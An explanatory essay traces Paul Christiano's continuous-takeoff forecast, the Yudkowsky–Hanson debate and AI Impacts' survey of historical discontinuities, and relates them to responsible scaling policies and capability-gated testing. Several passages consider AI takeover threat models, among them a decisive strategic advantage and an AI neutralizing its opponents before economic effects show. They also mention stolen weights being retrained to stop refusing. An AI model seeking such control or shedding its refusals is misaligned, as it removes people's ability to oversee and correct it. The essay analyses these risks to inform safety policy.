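# Continuous-takeoff forecasting and the origins of responsible scaling policies

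## What takeoff and responsible scaling policies are

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would stop building or releasing stronger models until those protections improve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first one on September 19, 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of the idea. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, and has since become an independent organisation called METR.

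Five years earlier, Christiano had made a well-known forecast that AI would approach and pass human ability gradually, without a sudden jump. Researchers call that passage takeoff. Christiano was thus behind both a leading forecast of gradual progress and a policy of waiting for warning signs before acting. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the forecast had anything to do with the policy, partly because "gradual" has several meanings.

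### How a responsible scaling policy works

METR illustrates the idea with biological weapons. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today. A future language model might supply that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by guiding them through laboratory protocols. The developer would have to keep users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic (2023) judged that this retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

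The rule covers building a model as well as releasing it because the weights could be stolen. A developer must keep a model out of use if it cannot prevent misuse, and should not build a model with this ability at all if it cannot protect the weights. If a developer that cannot protect the weights finds that it already has such a model, METR would have it secure them as well as it can and develop no more such models until its security is good enough.

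A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic set this threshold at a model that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. It defined catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It grouped the required protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

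A responsible scaling policy doesn't require anyone to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. METR presented this as an advantage, because people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry could both accept a rule that halts development if tests find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue if they do not. METR added in parentheses that the evaluations must be accurate enough. That condition is important because a test can warn of a danger only if the danger develops in a way the test can detect.

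### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, though definitions vary. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI largely through historical evidence, describes takeoff loosely as AI's change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

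Continuity is a separate property. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before. A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so that we would expect 610 today. If a new device reaches 800 instead, it is 190 units above the trend, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate, and a jump of a hundred years or more large.

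This measure compares a technology with its own past, so a steep trend that continues contains no discontinuity. An ability that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, but that growth is continuous with the past if the ability was already doubling every month the year before. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also separates speed from continuity in its textbook, noting that a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can include surprising breakthroughs. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but the slope is still too steep to want to ski down.

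Christiano held this kind of view. In 2018 he used "slow takeoff" for a world in which economic output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained. He also thought an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, was very likely. He disagreed with people who expected a sudden takeoff about what would happen before that point, particularly whether weaker systems would already have transformed the world. He was not certain of the answer, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

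The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word "slow" leads people to confuse the smoothness of progress with its timing, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. "Continuous" also avoids this confusion, but it doesn't specify which measure of progress is continuous.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

One meaning concerns calendar time. Bostrom's categories and Christiano's test of economic doublings both measure it, and it matters to anyone who has to pass a law, train staff or rebuild a security system while AI improves. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, Tom Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. That is gradual compared with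 Bostrom's "minutes to days", but still a short time for a legislature to respond.

Progress can also be gradual in training effort, meaning that a little more effort makes a model only a little more capable. This effort is usually measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted so that more efficient algorithms count as more computation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson's framework assumes capabilities rise continuously as developers add computation and improve their algorithms.

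The time needed for a given increase in effort can change. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes eight months. If growth sped up to 64-fold a year, perhaps because AI systems had taken over part of the research, the same increase would take four months. Capability would rise as smoothly with effort as before, but people would have half the time to respond. Effort also includes more than the training run itself. METR counts better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as scaling, since each can make an existing model more capable.

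The remaining meaning is that observers can see the growth as it happens. Smooth growth in some underlying quantity does not guarantee this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading critic of Christiano's forecast, raised this objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He pointed out that one hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. A historian can find that precursor afterwards, but it would have been of little use as a warning.

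Economic statistics can hide progress in a similar way. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but barely affects total output until it is close to transformative. For example, if AI starts as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year while everything else stands still, it could make up about 3 percent of the economy after five years and half after ten. Someone who watched only world output would see most of the change in the last two or three years, while someone who tested the models directly might see it much earlier.

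Direct tests can also miss dangerous skills, because smooth average improvement can hide uneven progress in particular skills. Amodei called the general trend of rapid improvement predictable, but said it was very difficult to predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one such as the ability to construct biological weapons. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power. This was his argument for frequent testing, and it rests more on uncertainty about particular skills than on confidence in a smooth curve. Frequent tests can work when the date a skill will arrive is unknown, but they work much less well if the skill goes from absent to dangerous between two tests.

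### What a capability gate needs

A capability gate is a rule that stops development or release once a model shows a certain ability, unless the matching protections are in place. Every RSP contains at least one. A gate can prevent harm, rather than just record it, only if three conditions hold.

There must be a precursor, a weaker system that shows the danger in a milder form before a stronger one shows it in full. In Anthropic's description of its models in 2023, for example, a model at the lower tier might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. If models went straight from no help to expert help, a gate would have nothing to act on. The same would be true if nobody built the precursor or thought to examine it.

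Developers set warning-sign evaluations to trigger somewhat below the threshold. They must also run these tests often enough to catch the warning sign before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the warning sign appears at an effective compute of *W* and the threshold lies at *b* times *W*, where *b* is the size of the safety buffer. If a developer tests its models after every *k*-fold increase in effective compute, then in the worst case one test falls just short of *W* and finds nothing, and the next comes when the model has almost reached *k* times *W*. *k* must therefore be smaller than *b*, with some room to spare because evaluations take time and training may continue while they run.

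Nobody can measure *b* before a model has crossed the threshold, so a developer has to estimate it from how earlier abilities grew. A discontinuity in the dangerous ability would push *b* towards 1, and then no practical interval would be short enough. The tests may also miss what a model can do. METR conceded that the science was very new and that it might be impossible to build measures that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

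Finally, protections must be ready in the calendar time left. Better security against theft might take a company a year or two of hiring and engineering, whereas METR thought that the most extreme capabilities might require advances in basic science that would take a long and unpredictable time. A developer can gain time by pausing, and Anthropic committed to pause whenever it could scale faster than it could put the required protections in place. But a pause doesn't stop other developers. METR worried that cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested that an RSP might let a developer continue in some such cases if it openly declared that its scaling was no longer safe. The time left therefore depends on competitors and governments as well as on the technology.

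These precursor, testing and readiness conditions rely on different meanings of "gradual". The first two require the dangerous ability to grow gradually with training effort, in a way that tests can detect. The readiness condition requires that growth to take enough months for people to prepare. A takeoff could meet the first two conditions and fail the third if abilities rose smoothly with effective compute and triggered every test on schedule, but the whole rise was over before anyone could secure a data centre. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, however, Christiano (2023) wrote that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements could probably lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause. He worried more about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

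### Two claims about forecasts and policies

That passage could be read as a restatement of the 2018 forecast, which would imply two claims. The historical claim is that forecasts of continuous takeoff shaped the responsible scaling policies. The logical claim is that the policies work only if the forecasts are right.

Overlapping people and institutions make the historical claim plausible. Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and Amodei credited ARC with first suggesting such policies. Davidson modelled takeoff at Open Philanthropy, which also employed Holden Karnofsky. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) reported spending much of the preceding months trying to get RSPs adopted, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. These connections show that the forecasters' ideas could easily have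 reached the people who wrote the policies. Showing that they did would take more evidence, such as a draft or a statement in which someone derives a feature of the policy from an expectation about takeoff.

The logical claim needs no such evidence, because it concerns what must be true for a gate to work, whatever its designers intended. Either claim could be true without the other. The designers might have borrowed everything from biosafety rules without considering takeoff, and still produced a policy that a sudden jump would defeat. Or a belief in continuous takeoff might have inspired a policy that would work even if takeoff were not continuous, for instance because it requires strong protections so early that they would already be in place when a large jump came. The forecasts were also mostly about general capability or world output, whereas a gate depends on one dangerous ability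 at a time, so a forecast could be right about the economy and wrong about biology.

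## Christiano's case against a sudden jump (2008–2018)

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on a blog how AI would transform the world. The collected debate includes Yudkowsky's posts "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", in which he argued that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving it, and that a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up. Hanson expected AI to make the whole economy grow faster. He thought progress would come from many specialised improvements spread across many firms, so the leader would have rivals with AI nearly as good.

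Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's version of the gradual view less relevant. Christiano became the main defender of the gradual view.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a wider audience. Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it control everyone else's future. If takeoff lasts minutes to days, the leader probably gets one, because rivals and governments have no time to respond. Anyone who expected this had reason to concentrate on making one system safe in a world otherwise much like the present.

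### The argument of *Takeoff speeds*

Christiano disputed that picture in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which he posted on his blog on February 24. On the same day, Grace complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that years of debate had changed hardly anyone's mind. The essay introduced AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a collection of arguments on the subject that Christiano recommended to his readers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

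Christiano's basic argument is that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. The less intelligent AI would already transform the world, making the economy grow almost as fast as its successor could and giving its owners almost as much military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed, where its owners' rivals had systems nearly as good. Economic growth would pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent.

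The claim that a worse version comes first is hard to dispute. The argument depends more on the claim that the worse version would have almost as much effect. A bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river carries no traffic, and if AI is like the bridge, a nearly finished system might change very little. Christiano thought the history of technology supported his claim, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A mass of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction does not produce a slightly smaller explosion. But physicists could explain in advance why a bomb would behave this way, and Christiano said he would be fairly persuaded by arguments about AI that were anywhere near as strong. He had not found any, and suspected he had not yet heard the real reasons for his opponents' view.

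### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument for a sudden jump that he took most seriously came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet only humans have taken over the planet. If a small change to a brain can make that much difference, a small change to an AI might too. On this argument, an AI comparable to a chimpanzee would be nearly useless, but the next version could be overwhelmingly powerful.

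Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, so evolution could leave large, easy improvements in those abilities unmade for millions of years. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even though a group that accumulates knowledge can outcompete every group that does not. When conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along. Christiano expected progress to be smooth in whatever people are optimizing and potentially very abrupt in everything else. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have directed all its abilities towards useful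 work. He thought such a system, if introduced in 2018, would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

He also put a limit on how much a sudden jump in the fossil record should raise our confidence that intelligence is inherently jumpy. Suppose that before looking at the record we give a probability *p* to the story in which evolution was simply optimizing for something else, and that this story would lead us to expect a jump. The probability of seeing a jump is then at least *p*, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one can multiply that confidence by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, someone who started at 20 percent can go no higher than 40. The limit is only useful if Christiano's story was reasonably plausible to begin with, since a *p* of 5 percent would allow a twentyfold increase.

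The answer is also weaker for differences among people. John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, but he was far better at mathematics and science than most people. Evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so it is harder to attribute this gap to a lack of selection.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split the answer into two claims. The first was that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second was that AI developers will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes available to them. He gave the first a probability of 50 percent and the second 30 percent.

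On the first, Ngo thought it almost as likely that culture is of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough. He cited work by Lewis and Laland on how reliably animals copy skills from one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill survives for about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 percent, it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could double how long knowledge lasts, and the effect grows as copying approaches perfection. In that case, the sudden payoff would be a fact about intelligence rather than an oversight by evolution, and AI developers would encounter it too.

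On the second, Ngo doubted that people would do much better than evolution at spotting what they had missed. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticized them. An oversight may also matter more in AI than in other technologies, because training, rather than a human engineer, determines most of a model's details. If a good idea is worth more when more computation is available, an idea that would have modestly improved a small model could produce a big jump when somebody finally tries it in a large one. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train a model on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, which would put them in much the same position as evolution.

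Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo was arguing about the wrong thing. Shah said Christiano's answer requires only that people aim at something different from evolution, not that they be cleverer than it. Even a very clumsy developer who kept whichever systems were most useful would get continuous improvement in usefulness. Shah also thought it strange to infer jumps from a lack of understanding, since a deep understanding of physics made the sudden jump to nuclear weapons possible. Ngo responded with a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they build one. Christiano would presumably expect steadier progress than in the human case, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

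Nobody can run that experiment, and Ngo did not claim to have settled the question. One commenter noted that if both claims had to hold, Ngo's own numbers gave Christiano's answer only about a 15 percent chance, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was by then evaluating a rebuttal to a rebuttal, and that each step took him further from the original question. His objection weakens one reason for dismissing the evolutionary evidence but adds little independent evidence that AI progress will jump.

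### Missing insights, thresholds and feedback

Christiano answered each of the other arguments for a fast takeoff in only one sentence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce these answers because Yudkowsky went through the essay under its original headings.

Several of the arguments for a sudden jump assume that something essential is missing until late. For example, AGI might depend on a single crucial insight, and the project that found it would leap ahead. Christiano replied that technologies had seldom developed this way, and he asked the other side for its best historical examples. He thought earlier AI applications were the closest comparison, and said they had depended relatively little on key insights. Another argument is that AGI might emerge as a side effect of other work, before anyone had invested much in it. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to spend heavily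 on it. Spending matters because a neglected technology may still have large, cheap improvements available, whereas people in a crowded field have usually made those already.

Another version concerns universality, the ability to keep learning and improving without any fixed limit. If early AI is like a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks, then at some point the handicap disappears and the AI can suddenly learn anything. Christiano thought this picture was wrong. He argued that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slow and expensive systems to get it early, and the first universal AI will be too weak to transform anything. He suspected that people could already have built such a system in 2018 and had not bothered because it would have been very slow, though his argument did not depend on this. Some people also believed that understanding tends to "click", so that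 an AI might go from grasping little to grasping almost everything. Christiano admitted that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit.

The argument from recursive self-improvement goes back to the 2008 debate. Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but he said that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, and would already have made progress faster. In the 2021 exchange he gave an example. AI first makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to no more than a year, however many doublings there were. In reality some bottleneck would intervene, but the example shows that a takeoff of Christiano's kind could be both continuous and fast.

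The remaining arguments for a sudden jump concern training, deployment and automation. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it once, so a very powerful system might appear all at once when a training run finishes. Christiano answered that if it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. Another argument was that powerful AI could spread much faster than ordinary software, which businesses take years to adopt. Christiano replied that there would be systems in between that took an intermediate time to deploy. Finally, a process might speed up sharply when the last human worker leaves it. Christiano thought that by that stage the humans would be improving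 the output only modestly, and that their departure would not suddenly remove a bottleneck.

Christiano did not think these arguments made a fast takeoff likely even when taken together, because he considered each of them perfectly consistent with continuous change. Most of his answers propose that an intermediate system would come before powerful AI, but they do not establish how long before. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that "before" might mean five days rather than five years, a difference that is crucial for policymakers.

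### The output test in numbers

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling of world output to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, any steadily growing economy that doubled in a year would automatically meet the definition, because a four-year period containing that year would also include a doubling.

To double in *n* years, output must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year, which is 19 percent annual growth for a four-year doubling and 100 percent for a one-year doubling. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Even the slow takeoff therefore requires growth about six times as fast as today's. Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. An economy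 could meet Christiano's four-year condition without ever growing that fast.

A takeoff can fail Christiano's test for slowness without any discontinuity. If annual growth rises to 10, 20, 30 and then 50 percent before output doubles in the fifth year, output reaches about 2.6 times its starting level in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 5, 10 and then 30 percent before the doubling year, output rises only about 55 percent in those four years, so the takeoff is fast. Yet even in the second case, anyone following the statistics would have known before the doubling year began that something extraordinary was happening.

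AI Impacts applied the four-to-one ratio to history, looking for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though any estimate of world output in those periods is very rough. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Davidson notes that world growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, although income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant rate for the last 150. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would resume the older pattern of acceleration at a much higher speed.

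### Output as a measure

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that world output is the wrong thing to measure. He cared about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and saw no reason why it should coincide with faster growth. Both would result from advances in AI, but after different delays. Before a new technology shows up in world output, businesses have to adopt it and governments have to permit it. To take control, an AI would only have to neutralize its opponents, which might take much less time.

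Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching only the economy would have missed the change in who held power. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the analogy was far from perfect. The conquests took centuries, and their victims could easily see them happening. He proposed judging takeoff by what matters to people trying to reduce the risk, such as whether there are warning shots and how well people understand the danger.

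By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past technologies. Companies could deploy a system and see economic effects in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but kept his view. The disagreement is mainly about whether adoption can keep up with invention. The history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide if AI does much of the work of adoption itself.

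*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related point that steady progress in AI might barely show in total output until late. Christiano replied in the comments. He first assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit, equal to human output, to three units, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only one eighty-first of a unit. If human output had stayed flat at one unit, the total would have risen from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of a doubling. With human output growing at 3 percent a year, the total would have grown by a factor of about 2.2, so this takeoff narrowly counts as slow by Christiano's test.

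If AI output grows somewhat faster, quadrupling every year, the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth is just as smooth. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI produces only about half as much as people do, and the economy has grown by only about two thirds over the previous four years. In this simple model, whether the takeoff counts as fast depends on whether AI output more than triples each year.

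Christiano thought that it was already growing faster than that, so the simple model pointed to a fast takeoff. He gave several reasons why the real economy would be slower. People and AI systems would probably complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. In one form of this, AI systems would be able to handle short tasks much earlier than long ones, and he saw perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Building computers takes time, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the research. Investment in AI could not keep growing so quickly once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

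On the other hand, AI systems might devote a much larger share of their labour to AI research than people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up when that labour was equivalent to millions of people, long before it reached billions. Another commenter thought people would soon add so little to what AI could do alone that complementarity could be ignored, and said changing their mind on this would make them expect a slow takeoff.

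In this reply, Christiano also raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 percent when he wrote the essay to 40–50 percent. Nearly all of that was in worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast. Over the same period, his probability of an abrupt leap had fallen below 10 percent. He had become less confident that takeoff would be slow in his economic sense, but more confident that it would be continuous. A capability gate depends much more on continuity, since developers can test a model before it affects the economy, though a faster takeoff would leave them less time to act on the results.

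### Time to respond

Christiano also explained in the essay why the speed of takeoff mattered. If takeoff is slow, he wrote, people will be able to see that a transformation is coming long before AI could kill them. Researchers will have some time to experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers will have time to understand AI and respond to it. But he cautioned that the whole process would take only a few years in a rapidly changing world, and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

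This is the earliest known passage in which Christiano drew a conclusion about policy from his forecast, five and a half years before the first responsible scaling policy. It contains two ideas that those policies also rely on: that signs of danger will come before catastrophe, and that people should decide in advance what to do about them. Christiano did not mention in it testing models for particular abilities or stopping development when a test finds one. The signs he described were changes in the world at large that everyone would notice, and Kokotajlo's objection applies to those much more than to laboratory tests. One could reasonably infer that Christiano still had the two ideas in mind when he worked on scaling policies, but preparing for a danger before it arrives is also ordinary prudence, which people recommend in many fields without any theory of takeoff.

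A slow takeoff could also make some problems harder. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful AI would have only humans to contend with, and if it were safe, it might be able to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, different groups could control many powerful systems, some of them unsafe, and the safe systems would have to compete with the unsafe ones. Preparing for one case could therefore leave people badly prepared for the other.

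In 2019, fourteen months after the essay appeared, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether anyone had written a serious answer to it. One reason the reader gave was that priorities in AI policy depended on how likely a sudden jump was. In the thread, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, replied that its staff were the most prominent believers in a fast takeoff and had not found the time to write a thorough response.

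## The AI Impacts survey of historical discontinuities (2015–2020)

Christiano thought the history of technology supported him, and he referred readers to AI Impacts for more. AI Impacts published a systematic survey of sudden jumps in past technologies two years after his essay. The page he recommended, which is easily confused with the survey, relies on a much smaller and unfinished collection of cases.

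### The evidence available in 2018

AI Impacts published that page, on the likelihood of a discontinuity around the development of AGI, on February 23, 2018, the day before Christiano's essay. In it, AI Impacts first considers how often any technology jumps, then whether some feature of AI makes a jump more likely than usual. It had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, and noted that its investigation was incomplete. A footnote lists nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. AI Impacts last edited the page in May 2020, so Christiano may have read slightly different wording.

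Some of AI Impacts' historical work predates Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in whatever people are optimizing. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* appeared in 2014. In 2015, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggested that jumps might be rare where they matter most, because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about and can usually find plenty of small ones. Christiano's claim is close to this. He could have taken the idea from AI Impacts, but Grace wrote in 2018 that he "had basically the same idea at the same time" as she did, which suggests parallel work. He cannot have relied on the finished survey, because *Historic trends in structure heights*, one of its larger case studies, came out in July 2018 and the main results followed in April 2020.

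On the 2018 page, AI Impacts also answered some arguments for a jump that Christiano's essay did not treat separately. One is that smooth technical progress can produce a sudden payoff, as when boats gradually improve until they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied by supposing that a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to build the faster one. They would pass 500 metres per second early and at great expense, so the speed of guns would jump without a jump in value for money.

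That argument covers things people want, and AI Impacts explicitly excluded measures that nobody is trying to improve. It also expected very narrow measures to improve less smoothly than broad ones. For example, miles travelled per dollar should improve less smoothly for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and less smoothly for scooters than for transport of any kind. A capability gate has to track abilities that are both narrow and mostly unintended. Help with biological weapons may still improve fairly steadily, because it draws on a general knowledge of biology that developers want their models to have, but nobody is paying for steady improvement in the dangerous part.

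Another argument was that a machine able to replace a person at a whole job must be adequate at every part of it, and will therefore be far better than a person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answered that machines usually begin by assisting people, as navigation computers already assist drivers, so each skill can be used once it is good enough. It conceded that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives badly.

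### How the survey measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) describes the survey as the work of several people between at least 2015 and 2019. They collected suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped, offering a bounty for good ones, then chose something to measure and looked for historical data. For each new data point, they compared the progress since the last data point with the previous rate of progress.

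The result depends heavily on that rate. In AI Impacts' example, a leap from 600 units to 800 in five years was a 95-year discontinuity because the technology had been gaining only two units a year. If it had been gaining 20, the same leap would have been a five-year discontinuity, too small for the survey, which counted only those of more than ten years. The result also depends on whether we expect growth to continue by a constant amount or a constant percentage. Two units on 600 is growth of a third of a percent a year, and if we project that percentage forward, the discontinuity shrinks from 95 years to about 81.

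The choice of shape can make a much bigger difference than that. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a curve that steepened towards infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

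To deal with doubtful trends, the researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected the data to contain many small errors but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the most important events.

### Results

The survey covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, of which 39 were of a hundred years or more. Only 14 were both that large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, because some events broke several records at once:

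- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC (three records for height)
- the *Great Eastern*, 1858 (two measures of ship size)
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon that fired shells 25 miles high, 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed for passengers and for weapons)
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
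- nuclear weapons, 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, 1987

Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The finished survey therefore gave somewhat less support to the gradual view than the page Christiano had recommended, which describes the base rate as extremely low.

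Whether nuclear weapons count as a discontinuity depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half to about twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But they may not have improved explosive power per dollar at all. AI Impacts estimated that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the figure for the bombs to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a jump.

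The usual explanation for the jump in power is the chain reaction, which Yudkowsky used as an analogy for AI that improves itself. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* instead attributes the jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, since older explosives also used chain reactions and there was no energy source of intermediate strength. AI Impacts saw no obvious equivalent in AI. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* agrees about the energy gap but also gives the chain reaction some weight, because it makes a weak nuclear weapon hard to build. It considers the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. If that is right, nuclear weapons prove that large jumps happen but are a poor guide to how often they do.

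The first transatlantic telegraph cable greatly sped up short messages but may not have sped up long ones. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts calculated a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and a second one, eight years after the first, produced another discontinuity, of 1,335 years.

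The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest still standing. AI Impacts explains that several record-holders had lost their spires or fallen down, so the second list includes shorter cathedrals that were then the tallest standing, which makes recent progress look faster. Grace judged only the 54-year figure robust, so the tower is not among the ten events.

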